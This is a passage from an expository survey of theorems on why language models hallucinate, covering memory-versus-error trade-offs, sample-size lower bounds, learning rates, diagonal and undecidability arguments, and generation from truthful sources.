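A dictionary also takes up space. In the ten-character example, it might need an entry for each of the 2.1 × 10¹⁴ short strings, or about 4.3 petabytes at 20 bytes per entry. A finite dictionary is enough for any given distribution and tolerance, but no fixed size is enough for every distribution. Suzuki and colleagues allow the trained model to be as large as necessary, whereas a neural network has a fixed number of parameters.

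In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) analyze the effect of limited storage. Their model does membership testing, which means deciding whether a statement is on a list of known facts. The facts are chosen at random from a much larger set of plausible statements, so they have no pattern the model could learn. The training data are perfect, and every statement outside the list counts as false. These assumptions remove the problem of unseen facts, so the only remaining difficulty is storing the known ones.

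Their main result is a rate-distortion theorem, which relates a system's memory use to the errors it must make. It applies in the limit where facts become a vanishing share of all plausible statements. The model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a given level of permitted errors, the minimum memory per fact, in bits, is the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of false statements. This divergence measures how strongly a typical fact's score distinguishes it from a false statement.

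A model that answers yes or no, never forgets a fact, and accepts a share f of false statements needs at least log₂(1/f) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting one in a million takes about 20. Forgetting some facts saves a little memory. A model that rejects 10% of the facts and accepts 1% of false statements needs about 5.5 bits per fact. If false statements outnumber facts a million to one, a model that accepts one in a million of them still accepts about as many falsehoods as facts. As f approaches zero, the memory needed per fact grows without limit, unless the model rejects everything.

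More data can therefore make a model of fixed size worse at this task. Suppose a model has ten billion bits available for such facts and forgets none of them. With a billion facts, it has ten bits for each and must accept at least 0.1% of false statements. With five billion, it has two bits for each, and the minimum rises to 25%. The memorizer avoids this trade-off only because its dictionary grows with the data.

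Guo and Li show that under logarithmic loss, a standard training objective that penalizes confident errors heavily, the most memory-efficient model gives every fact the same high confidence score. It gives most false statements a score of zero, but it gives the rest the same score as the facts. No confidence threshold can therefore remove these errors without also rejecting every fact.

Guo and Li's experiments roughly match this prediction. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models scored some strings outside the list as highly as those on it. In the model with one parameter per string, the measured divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identification numbers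 or real book numbers. In twelve such runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

This theorem counts errors over random false statements, which may differ greatly from the questions people ask, so f is not a hallucination probability in Suzuki and colleagues' sense. The theorem matters most when "I don't know" counts as correct for facts outside the list, since a model then has to distinguish the facts it has stored from those it has not. The memorizer's dictionary does this perfectly, but it has to store every question in full. Guo and Li note that a language model can get a similar benefit by looking facts up in an external source, because its own memory then no longer limits how many facts it can use.

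## Why no amount of data fixed in advance is enough

A developer who has to collect all the training data at once needs to know in advance how much will be enough. No training procedure has a fixed amount that is enough for every distribution. A guarantee becomes possible if the developer knows something about the distribution, such as how long its inputs are.

### The theorem for language models

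Suzuki and colleagues prove that for every training procedure and every training-set size m, some ground truth and input distribution make the expected hallucination probability at least 1/2. For that same pair, the hallucination probability is 1/4 or more in at least a third of training runs. The proof takes more than 2m equally likely strings, applies the no-free-lunch theorem with p possible answers, and lets p grow without limit.

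With a few more strings, three possible answers are enough. Suppose there are 4m equally likely strings. The m examples cover at most a quarter of them, so the unseen mass is at least 3/4. If the ground truth picks one of three answers at random for each string, any model is wrong about an unseen string with probability at least 2/3. The expected error, averaged over ground truths, is therefore at least 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so some ground truth has an expected error of at least 1/2. By the reverse Markov step, the error for that ground truth is 1/4 or more with probability at least (1/2 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4) = 1/3.

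For m = 1,000, the ground truth in this argument is a list of 4,000 questions with one answer each. Any computer could store that list, so the failure doesn't come from the limits of computation. The inputs can also be short. With 26 letters and a space, there are 19,683 strings of three characters, more than enough for the 4,000 questions. Strings of nine characters would be enough for the argument to apply to a developer with a trillion examples.

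The hard distribution depends on m, as if an opponent chose it after the developer announced m. Once the opponent has settled on 4,000 equally likely strings, the developer can reduce the memorizer's expected error to 1% by collecting about 18,400 examples. But if the developer had announced 18,400 at the start, the opponent would have used 73,600 strings. Antos and Lugosi find such bounds unsatisfactory for the same reason as Bousquet and colleagues do.

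### Bounds on input length

As the memorizer's proof showed, a bound on input length restores a uniform guarantee. Suzuki and colleagues allow the bound to be a function B(n) that approaches 1 as n grows, where at least a share B(n) of all inputs have at most n characters. For example, a developer might know that at least 90% of questions have at most 100 characters and at least 99% have at most 300. For any such B, the memorizer satisfies a uniform guarantee over all distributions that respect the bound. A service can also create a bound by refusing inputs above a certain length.

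Suzuki and colleagues show that even a cleverer procedure would need an enormous training set by constructing a distribution that respects the bound and makes many strings equally likely. Let k(n) be the number of strings with at most n characters, and let N be the smallest value of k(n)/B(n) over all n, rounded down. If the N shortest strings are equally likely, the share with at most n characters is either k(n)/N or 1. Both are at least B(n), so the distribution respects the bound. By the no-free-lunch theorem applied to these N strings, some ground truth gives an expected hallucination probability of at least 1/2.

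As printed, their theorem covers training sets of up to N examples, but the no-free-lunch theorem it relies on requires at least twice as many strings as examples, so the range should end at N/2. An example with a strict length limit confirms that the printed range is too wide. Suppose no input has more than ten characters and B gives no information about shorter lengths. Then N is the number of strings of up to ten characters, about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. Berend and Kontorovich show that with k possible inputs and m ≤ k examples, the expected probability mass of unseen inputs is at most e^(−m/k). After N examples, the memorizer's expected error is therefore at most 37% on every distribution that respects the limit, which is less than 1/2.

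The corrected theorem still shows that about 10¹⁴ examples are too few for any training procedure when inputs can be up to ten characters long. The number needed grows exponentially with the length limit, as does the number of possible strings.

For smaller errors, the memorizer is nearly optimal. When m is larger than k, Berend and Kontorovich's hardest distributions leave an expected unseen mass close to the memorizer's upper bound of k/(em). If each question has many possible answers, every procedure gets nearly all of the unseen mass wrong on some ground truth. With the ten-character limit, an expected error of 1% therefore takes about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ examples, and no procedure needs noticeably fewer. Suzuki and colleagues' lower bound is not always exponential, though. Suppose B requires only that at least one input in a thousand be blank, and allows the rest to be very long. There is one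 blank string, so k(0)/B(0) is 1/0.001, and N is at most 1,000 whatever B requires at greater lengths. The theorem then rules out only training sets of up to 500 examples.

The exponential growth returns when the developer wants a smaller error. If B allows 5% of the inputs to have 25 characters, an opponent can spread that 5% evenly over all 6 × 10³⁵ strings of that length and put the other 95% on one short question. Any procedure can quickly learn the answer to the short question, but if the long questions have many possible answers and no pattern linking them, bringing the expected error below 2.5% takes about 8 × 10³⁶ examples.

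### The exact condition for a uniform guarantee

A bound on length is sufficient for a uniform guarantee but not necessary. One counterexample is the family of distributions that each put all their probability on a single string. The string can be any length, so no length bound holds for the whole family. But one clean example contains the only question users will ever ask and an acceptable answer, so the memorizer makes no errors after seeing it.

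What matters is how much of the distribution the training data leave unseen. Suzuki and colleagues do not state the exact condition, but it follows from the averaging argument and the memorizer's error bound. Let U(m, μ) be the expected unseen mass after m examples from a distribution μ. If the ground truth can be anything, a family of distributions has a uniform guarantee exactly when the largest value of U(m, μ) in the family approaches zero as m grows. (If there is no largest value, the smallest upper bound takes its place.)

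To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose the developer wants an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Choose m large enough that U(m, μ) is at most εδ for every μ in the family. By Markov's inequality, the unseen mass is ε or more with probability at most δ. The memorizer errs only on unseen inputs, so its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. More data can only reduce the unseen mass, so the same guarantee holds for every larger training set.

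To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the largest value of U(m, μ) doesn't approach zero. Since U(m, μ) never increases with m, the largest value stays above some c > 0 at every m. For any m, the opponent can then choose a distribution in the family with an expected unseen mass of more than c. If the correct answer for each string is picked at random from two options, any procedure gets at least half of the unseen mass wrong on average. Some ground truth therefore gives an expected error of at least c/2. By the reverse Markov step, the error is at least c/4 with probability at least c/4. So no m is large enough to guarantee an error below c/4 with confidence above 1 − c/4.

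The table applies the condition to five families. The last column gives the number of examples that reduces the memorizer's expected error to 1% on every distribution in the family.

| Family of distributions | Largest expected unseen mass after m examples | Examples for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All distributions over strings | As close to 1 as the opponent wants | No number is enough |
| All probability on one string | 0 | 1 |
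| Probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, given to any strings | About 1.44/m | 144 |
| At most 1,000 strings, of any length | At most 368/m | 36,800 |
| All strings of up to ten characters | At most 7.9 × 10¹³/m | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ |

In the third family, infinitely many strings can occur and any of them may be the most common. The guarantee is still uniform, because the unseen mass depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which string has which. Berend and Kontorovich generalize this example using what they call the plateau length, the largest number of inputs whose probabilities lie within a factor of two of one another. It is 1 for the halving probabilities. They prove that the expected unseen mass is at most a constant times the plateau length divided by m, so any family with a bounded plateau length has a uniform guarantee. Similarly, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative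 entropy* gives guarantees for estimating unknown probabilities that adapt to how many outcomes effectively matter when the total number is very large.

The condition is exact only because the ground truth is unrestricted and no single answer is acceptable for every question. If the ground truth comes from a class with finite VC dimension, a uniform guarantee is possible even when nearly all inputs are new.

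Another way to relax the promise is to let the training-set size depend on the ground truth but not on the distribution. Bousquet and colleagues report a theorem by Benedek and Itai that, for yes/no answers, this works exactly when a numbered list of classes, each with a finite VC dimension, covers all the possible ground truths. No such list covers every yes/no rule over strings. Given any such list, we can assign each class a group of strings that is larger than the class's VC dimension and shares no strings with the other groups. At least one labeling of each group matches no rule in its class, so a rule that uses such a labeling on every group belongs to none of the classes. Every procedure therefore has a ground truth for which no training-set size is enough for all distributions.

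### Slow learning on a single distribution

Suppose now that the distribution stays the same while the developer collects more data from it. For any procedure that gives yes/no answers and any rate, however slow, some distribution makes the error exceed that rate infinitely often. *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) proves a version for problems where even the best rule makes some errors. In that version, the rate applies to the gap between the procedure's error and the lowest achievable error. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) restates the result with the necessary qualification that the error need not exceed 1/2.

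In Berend and Kontorovich's slow distributions, the difficulty comes from very rare inputs. To keep the unseen mass high after t examples, they give enough of the total probability to inputs that each have probability below 1/t². A sample of t examples misses any one of these inputs with probability at least 1 − 1/t, so it misses nearly all of them. Suppose 11% of questions come from a pool in which each question has probability below one in a trillion. The pool must contain more than 110 billion questions, so a million examples leave almost all of it unseen. Adding pools of ever rarer questions keeps the unseen mass above the chosen rate at every sample size.

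These distributions are slow for every procedure, not only for the memorizer. Suppose we fix one of them and choose the correct answer to each question at random from two options. At every sample size m, any procedure's error, averaged over ground truths, is then at least half of the expected unseen mass. If the error eventually fell below a quarter of the expected unseen mass and stayed there for nearly every ground truth, this average would eventually drop below half, which is impossible. So for at least one ground truth, the error is above a quarter of the expected unseen mass at infinitely many sample sizes. That ground truth depends on the procedure, but the same input distribution works for every procedure.

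A developer can't rule out this problem from the learning curve so far. If 90% of questions come from a short list and 10% from an astronomically large pool, the memorizer's error falls quickly to about 10% and then hardly moves. The early part of the curve would look much the same if that 10% came from a pool of moderate size.

### Three possible rates

Devroye's theorem places no restriction on the ground truth. Bousquet and colleagues study the case where it comes from a known class of yes/no rules. They call a class learnable at a rate R(n) if one procedure has an expected error of at most C·R(cn) after n examples on every distribution that some rule in the class fits. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They prove that for any class with at least three rules, the best achievable rate is always exponential (e⁻ⁿ), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow.

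Rules about birth dates illustrate the two faster rates. Suppose the correct rule is "yes to everyone born on or after a certain date", with dates counted in whole days from some starting day. Suppose also that the model answers "yes" only to people born later than the latest "no" in its training data. Once the data include someone born on the last possible "no" day, the model makes no more errors. The chance that the data still lack such a person falls exponentially. If the rule uses exact moments of birth, with unlimited decimal places, there may always be a small gap between the latest "no" and the true boundary. The gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and no procedure can do better on every distribution.

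Bousquet and colleagues explain the difference through a game. An opponent names a person, the learner guesses yes or no, and the opponent declares the guess wrong, which is allowed only if some rule in the class fits all the answers declared so far. With exact moments, the opponent can go on forever by naming someone born between the latest "no" and the earliest "yes". With whole days, the learner can keep guessing "no" until the opponent declares a "yes", after which only finitely many earlier days remain in doubt. A class has an exponential rate exactly when the opponent cannot force the game to continue forever.

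A second game distinguishes classes with a linear rate from those that require arbitrarily slow rates. The opponent names one person in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and must be able to give each group any combination of answers. If the class lets the opponent continue forever, it requires arbitrarily slow rates. The class of all yes/no rules over strings lets the opponent do this, because the opponent can name new strings in every round and earlier answers don't restrict later ones.

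These rates have little to do with whether a uniform guarantee exists. Suppose there is a village with one inhabitant, another with two, and so on without end, and the correct rule says yes to some or all of the people in one village and no to everyone else. Such rules can label a village of any size in every possible way, so the class of these rules has infinite VC dimension and no training-set size works for all distributions. But a single "yes" in the training data identifies the village and leaves only finitely many possible rules. Bousquet and colleagues show that classes of this kind have an exponential rate on every distribution.

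*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the theorem to questions with any fixed number of possible answers, proving that the same three rates are the only possible ones. Free-form text has no fixed number of possible answers, but learning unrestricted ground truths over text is still arbitrarily slow, because learning those that use only two answers already is. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) considers only empirical risk minimization, for which there is a fourth possible rate, log(n)/n, which is slightly slower than linear. Bousquet and colleagues also give an example of a class that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some versions of empirical risk minimization are arbitrarily slow.

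### When question frequencies follow a power law

The three rates describe whole classes, but the learning curve on a single distribution can have many other shapes. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives several of them for a procedure that, like the memorizer, only recalls what it has seen. If finitely many questions are equally likely, the error falls exponentially. If infinitely many questions can occur, the error can't keep falling faster than 1/m. The case closest to language is a power law, in which the jth most common question has probability proportional to j⁻ᵃ for some a > 1. Hutter notes that real data, such as word frequencies in text, often follow such a law.

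Suppose the answers have no pattern. After m examples, the training data contain most of the questions with a probability well above 1/m and few of those with a probability well below it. The boundary lies at a rank of about m^(1/a). The total probability of all questions beyond rank J is proportional to J^(1−a), so the error falls like

m^(−(1−1/a)).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(a/(a−1)) times as much data. For a = 2 this is four times as much, and for a = 1.1 it is 2,048 times as much. The table gives the memorizer's expected error, with the probabilities scaled to add up to exactly 1. (Hutter's scaling is approximate and gives somewhat larger errors, but with the same exponents.)

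| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the error | Error after 1,000 examples | Error after a million | Examples for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.2% | 0.07% | 4,800 |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 9.4% | 0.9% | 830,000 |
| 1.2 | 64 times as much | 35% | 11% | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as much | 60% | 32% | 3.4 × 10²² |

A developer who knows that a is exactly 2 can fix the size of the training set in advance without knowing which questions are common, because the unseen mass doesn't depend on that. Knowing only that a is greater than 1 is not enough. As a approaches 1, the expected unseen mass at any given m approaches 1, so no size fixed in advance guarantees a small error for every such power law. Even a good estimate of a can leave the required size very uncertain. Lowering a from 1.2 to 1.1 multiplies the number of examples needed for an error of 1% by almost 20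 billion.

Hutter developed this model to explain why the errors of large neural networks fall as a power of the amount of data. Experiments have found exponents below 1/2, which in this model correspond to values of a below 2. However, the model leaves out generalization. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) models data generated by hidden rules, which a learner can infer from correlations once it has enough examples. In the basic version of this second model, the error stays high at first and then drops around a threshold that depends on the number and depth of the rules.

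A power-law learning curve is weak evidence that a model is memorizing. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the same exponent from a general model of how people, organizations and machines gain experience, and identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of indistinguishable shape. Novikov concludes that an observed curve doesn't reveal the learning system's internal structure.

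## One trained model and its errors on infinitely many inputs

The guarantees so far let a procedure use fresh examples from each distribution before its model is applied to that distribution. Reading (a) instead concerns a single model that has finished training.

Since a distribution can put all its probability on one input, a single trained model succeeds on every distribution only if it makes no errors. If it makes 1,000 errors, correcting 999 of them still leaves its worst-case hallucination probability at 1.

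Some ground truths allow an error-free model. If a program can work out an acceptable answer to every input, that program is an error-free model, because these theorems count any program that turns text into text as a language model. A proof that reading (a) is unattainable in general must therefore use a ground truth that no model matches on every input.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply Cantor's diagonal argument to language models. They number the models and all possible inputs. They then define the ground truth so that the only acceptable answer to input i is a string that none of the first i models gives. Such a string always exists, because there are infinitely many strings and the i models give at most i different answers.

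The table shows the first three steps. Each acceptable answer is the first letter of the alphabet that none of the relevant models outputs. For input 3, the three models output a, b and d, so the acceptable answer is c.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | a | b | a |
| Model 2 | b | a | b |
| Model 3 | a | c | d |
| Only acceptable answer | b | c | c |

Model 1 is wrong about every input. Model 2 is right about input 1 but wrong from input 2 onwards, and model 3 is wrong from input 3 onwards. In general, model k is wrong about input k and every later input, so each model on the list is right about at most finitely many inputs.

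More training doesn't help, because the list includes each model after no training examples, after one, after two and so on. The training examples come from a ground truth that is itself defined using the trained models. Xu and colleagues avoid circularity by presenting the examples in the order of the input list and numbering the models so that the first i have trained only on inputs before input i. Those models' answers to input i are therefore fixed before the acceptable answer is chosen. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't help either, because the two together are just another program.

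The construction needs many possible answers, because if the only answers are yes and no, the ground truth can't differ from two models that disagree. It can still contradict one model per input, and each model then errs infinitely often if the ground truth returns to it infinitely often, for example in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) attempt a proof of this kind in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, but their formula picks a different model for every input, so it guarantees only one error per model.

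Xu and colleagues also prove a version in which the ground truth is sensible, such as a consistent ranking of films. At each stage, the model trains on every comparison among the films so far and then has to predict which of two new films ranks higher. The ranking places both new films above all the earlier ones, in whichever order makes the model wrong. This can go on forever without a contradiction, so the model gets the next question wrong at every stage of training.

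### Computable and uncomputable ground truths

Xu and colleagues prove their result for computably enumerable families of models, meaning that some program can list the code of every model in the family. One such family contains all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. They say this family includes all current language models.

For a family like this, the ground truth is computable, because a program can answer input i by running the first i models on it and returning a string that none of them gave. This program is an error-free model outside the family, so a larger family contains a model that satisfies reading (a) for this ground truth. The same holds when the family consists of all the models that one training procedure produces along the way, so every procedure has a computable ground truth that it never gets entirely right, though another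 procedure might.

Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger form, in which a single ground truth makes every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. Every model has a finite program, so a numbered list of all of them exists, and the construction works as before. But no program can print this list, because it would have to determine which programs give an answer to every input. Mohsin and colleagues incorrectly describe the list as computable. If it were, the ground truth would also be computable, so it would be on the list and would have to differ from itself.

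The stronger form also covers a model with a fixed database attached, since the two together are still a program. Xu and colleagues had exempted models that use external knowledge, because their theorem assumes that a model learns about the ground truth only from training examples.

The argument holds despite the common objection that real questions have many good answers. Suzuki and colleagues show in slides for a talk on their paper that the ground truth for input i can accept any or all strings except the answers of the first i models. But one model on the list always answers "I don't know". If it is number 1,000, "I don't know" is unacceptable for input 1,000 and every later input. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a ground truth that always accepts an abstention. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once a model answers some unseen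 question, there is a ground truth that makes the answer wrong.

For models that answer partly at random, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) constructs a "nemesis" query by declaring the model's most probable answer wrong. With p possible answers, the model gives that answer, and so errs, with probability at least 1/p. This is a weak bound when p is large. If only the model's least probable answer counts as correct instead, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/p, or 99.9% with 1,000 possible answers.

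Xu and colleagues also prove a positive result. If a program can list all the candidate ground truths, each a computable function with one answer per input, then one procedure eventually makes no errors, whichever candidate is true. It can return the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples so far. If the examples eventually rule out every wrong candidate ahead of the right one, the procedure returns the right one from then on and satisfies reading (a). The number of examples needed depends on the ground truth. Suzuki and colleagues decline to assume such a list, since nobody can guarantee that the ground truth for natural language is computable.

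Limits on running time give more familiar examples. There are 2ⁿ strings of n letters that use only a and b, so no model with the running time described above can list them for every n. Xu and colleagues gave this task to five models from the Llama and GPT families between December 2023 and May 2024, with three attempts at each length. All five failed at seven letters, where the full list has only 128 strings, or 896 characters. These failures aren't evidence for the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows without limit. All five models can produce a list of that length, so they must have failed for some other reason.

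### Questions about whether programs stop

A ground truth built to contradict a list of models is artificial, but some natural ground truths have the same effect. The halting problem is the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Mohsin and colleagues give a short proof that every model that answers yes or no when asked whether a program eventually stops makes infinitely many errors. If a model made only finitely many, a program could look up the correct answers to those questions in a table and use the model's answers for the rest. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, a model that runs each program for a million steps and answers "no" if it is still going would be wrong about the infinitely many programs that stop later.

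Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, use undecidable problems of this kind to argue for the much broader claim that every stage of a language model's work, from compiling training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination. They call such errors "structural hallucinations".

Their argument about retrieving facts illustrates the difficulty. They take the problem of deciding whether a program accepts a given string, which is related to the halting problem, and reduce it to deciding whether a program accepts only the correct string. As written, the reduction fails when the program also accepts other strings, but one can repair it by first modifying the program to reject them. Even the repaired proof shows only that no general method can predict the behaviour of every possible retrieval program,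 not that every retrieval program makes mistakes. The memorizing procedure's dictionary, for instance, always returns the answer stored under a question.

Similarly, undecidability implies that a model errs on some inputs, but not that it errs with non-zero probability. Those errors have no probability until someone specifies an input distribution, which may give all of them a probability of zero. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the undecidability argument more modestly, as showing that exhaustive real-time fact-checking is impossible in practice.

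Users do ask questions such as "Will this loop terminate?", and Mohsin and colleagues argue that the halting problem therefore matters in practice. But the theorem concerns the infinite collection of all such questions. For any one loop, either "yes" or "no" is correct, and a model may well be right about every loop that users submit.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues use an example about whole numbers to show that their theorem does not contradict their other result, that the memorizing procedure can make the hallucination probability as small as anyone likes. Suppose input 1 has probability 1/2, input 2 has probability 1/4, input 3 has probability 1/8 and so on. The inputs after the first m then have a combined probability of (1/2)ᵐ. A model that is right about the first 20 inputs and wrong about the rest makes infinitely many errors, but its hallucination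 probability is about one in a million.

Such a model always exists, even if no program can compute the whole ground truth, because a table of 20 answers is enough. The memorizer's proof showed that a long enough table also works for any distribution over strings.

The example depends on choosing the distribution before the model. If someone chooses the distribution afterwards, they can put all the probability on input 21, and the model is always wrong. They can also split the probability between inputs 20 and 21 to produce any hallucination probability in between. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how often users will encounter one, since even an infinite set of errors can have a probability of zero.

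### Whether the number or the probability matters

Suzuki and colleagues argue that probability is the better measure in practice, and support this with Claude Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem implies that a compression scheme can give codes to a small set of typical messages and ignore the rest, because the rest almost never occur. Suppose a message records 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Messages with at most 130 tails make up about 99.9% of what is sent, and 558 bits are enough to give each of them its own code. These messages are fewer than one in 10¹³³ of all possible messages, so the scheme fails on nearly every possible message but only about once in a thousand uses.

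The analogy is weak because a sender can see when a message has no code and transmit it uncompressed, while a user who receives a false birthday usually has no such warning. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that whether rare errors are acceptable can depend on the application, and claim only that they are negligible where information theory's treatment of errors causes no practical problems.

Rare errors matter more when there are many questions or when each error does a lot of harm. A service that answers a billion questions a day with a hallucination probability of one in a million gives 1,000 wrong answers a day. If each wrong answer costs $10 million, the average cost is $10 per question. Xu and colleagues cite an airline that was held liable for its chatbot's bad advice, and say that errors in decisions about human life are very likely to be unacceptable. These are reasons to demand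 a smaller hallucination probability or to weight errors by the harm they do, but they don't make the number of possible errors important in itself.

Attackers are a more serious problem for the probabilistic view, because they choose inputs after seeing the model. If 1% of the questions come from someone who has found inputs on which the model fails, the model's hallucination probability is at least 1%, however well it does on the rest. Training on those inputs may correct the errors, but the attacker can look for others. This situation is close to reading (a), in which the distribution can depend on the model. But the diagonal argument doesn't imply that an attacker will succeed, since all the errors it guarantees may be on inputs too long for anyone to submit.

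*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) objects to the similarly titled 2024 paper, which has different authors, on the grounds that real systems limit the length of their inputs. The number of possible inputs is then finite, so with enough data and resources, training could in principle cover all of them and remove every error. But for inputs of up to 1,000 characters, even an alphabet of 26 letters and a space would require a table with about 10¹⁴³¹ entries. No computer could store that table, so under a length limit the obstacle is size instead of computability.

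A counting argument, similar to one that Mohsin and colleagues use, shows how severe the limit on size can be. A one-terabyte model has 8 × 10¹² bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 × 10¹² possible models of that size. With the same alphabet, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ inputs of up to ten characters, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to label them yes or no. There are too few models to come close to every labelling, so for at least one labelling, every one-terabyte model is wrong about more than 38% of the inputs. If the inputs are equally likely, 38% is also a lower limit on the hallucination probability, and the diagonal argument can't provide such a limit. But that labelling has no pattern that a model of this size could exploit, which is probably not true of most questions people ask.

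Bowen Xu also disputes the positive result. He agrees that more data can largely mitigate hallucinations when training and use follow the same distribution, but argues that an intelligent system must cope with a future that may differ from its past. He gives the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. He concludes that generalization errors are inevitable, but his premise supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can guarantee there will be none. How often they occur depends on how much the questions or the correct answers change.

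The theorems have nevertheless shaped practical advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models without external aids, such as human control or a knowledge base, cannot be used automatically for safety-critical decisions. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, likewise calls for continuous human oversight on the grounds that hallucination is theoretically inevitable. Oversight may be wise, but the diagonal argument is a poor reason for it, because it applies equally to a model that errs on every second question and to one that would never err in a million years of use. To decide whether a model needs oversight, one must estimate how often it errs and how much harm the errors do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis offers little probabilistic insight, and they list measuring the risk of hallucination on real problems as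 an open question.

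## Learning to generate true statements from true examples alone

The results so far concern models that answer questions. A language model can also write statements of its own, for example when a user asks for some facts about Marie Curie. In that case, it matters how often the model produces each possible statement. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) studies a simple form of this problem, in which the training data contain only true statements and the trained model has to produce statements without any prompt.

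### A truthful source and the hallucination rate

Wu and colleagues start with the set of all possible statements, some of which are true. The true ones form the set of facts, T. A source produces the training examples independently from a distribution q, and it is truthful, meaning that q gives no probability to statements outside T. A trained model is also a distribution over statements, p. Its hallucination rate is the chance that a statement it produces is false:

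hall(p, T) = Pr[ x ∉ T ], with the statement x drawn from p.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. If it only states Einstein's birthday, and does so correctly, its rate is 0. The same model would be wrong about nearly everyone if it were used to answer questions about people's birthdays.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by imitating the source closely. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of statements. If a model is within 0.01 of the source in total variation distance, its hallucination rate is at most 0.01, because the source gives false statements a probability of zero. However, Wu and colleagues point out that developers cannot verify that a model is this close, since they don't know q. A model also doesn't need to be close to the source to have a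 low rate, as the model that generates statements only about Einstein shows.

A proper training procedure has to return a model from a given class, such as all the models that one neural network design can represent, while an improper procedure can return any distribution.

### Choosing between two candidate models

A proper procedure can fail even if the class contains only two models. Suppose one model always states that the retired teacher was born in May, and the other always states that the teacher was born in June. The training data contain only true statements about Einstein. Given these data, the procedure has a probability of at least 1/2 of returning a particular one of the two models. If that model states the wrong month, the hallucination rate is 1 in at least half of training runs, although the other model has a rate of 0.

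More statements about Einstein don't help, so even a non-uniform guarantee is impossible here. For at least one of the two birth months, the procedure picks the wrong model at least half the time at infinitely many training-set sizes. The memorizing procedure avoided this problem because its training data eventually covered nearly everything users asked about. In this example, both candidate models generate statements about something that never appears in the source.

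Choosing between two classification rules is easy because labelled examples reveal how often each rule is wrong. True statements alone don't reveal how often a generative model produces false ones, but checking a single output from each of two models would be enough to choose between them.

Wu and colleagues consider this example rather pathological, since neither model resembles the source. They therefore prove a stronger theorem in which one of the two models does. Any set of statements that is rare under the source is at most twice as likely under this model.

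The proof represents statements by numbers between 0 and 1. The low model picks numbers uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and the high model picks them uniformly between 0.5 and 1. The facts are those of either a low world or a high world. In the low world, every number in the lower half is true, and so are N hidden numbers scattered at random over the upper half. The source picks a number from the lower half with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks one of the hidden numbers. The low model is then always right, while the high model is always wrong because its chance of hitting one of finitely many hidden numbers is zero. The high world is the mirror image, with the hidden numbers in the lower half.

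In both worlds, the training data look like numbers drawn uniformly from the whole interval, because the hidden numbers are scattered uniformly. Only a repeated number can reveal which world the data came from. Two training examples both come from the hidden set with probability 1/4, and in that case they are the same number with probability 1/N. With n examples there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability of any repeat is below n²/(8N). If N is 2n², this bound is 1/16. For 1,000 training examples, that means a hidden set of two million numbers.

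Now suppose the procedure trains on n numbers drawn uniformly from the whole interval. It returns at least one of the two models with probability at least 1/2. Suppose this is the high model. In the low world, the data differ from uniform data in at most 1/16 of runs, so the procedure returns the high model there with probability at least 1/2 − 1/16 = 7/16, and every statement the high model produces is false. If it is the low model instead, the same happens in the high world. These probabilities are averages over the positions of the hidden numbers, so for at least one specific hidden set the failure probability is at least 7/16. Wu and colleagues compare the two worlds directly and get a failure probability above 1/3.

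The argument doesn't require infinitely many statements. If each model chooses among a trillion statements and two million of the wrong model's statements happen to be true, that model's hallucination rate is still 99.9998%.

Unlike the example about the teacher, this theorem rules out only a uniform guarantee, because the hidden set has to grow with n², and once the set is fixed, more data reveal it. With two million hidden numbers, 20,000 examples contain about 25 repeats on average, all of them in the half with the hidden numbers, so a procedure that returned the model for the other half would almost always be right.

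### Repeating the training data

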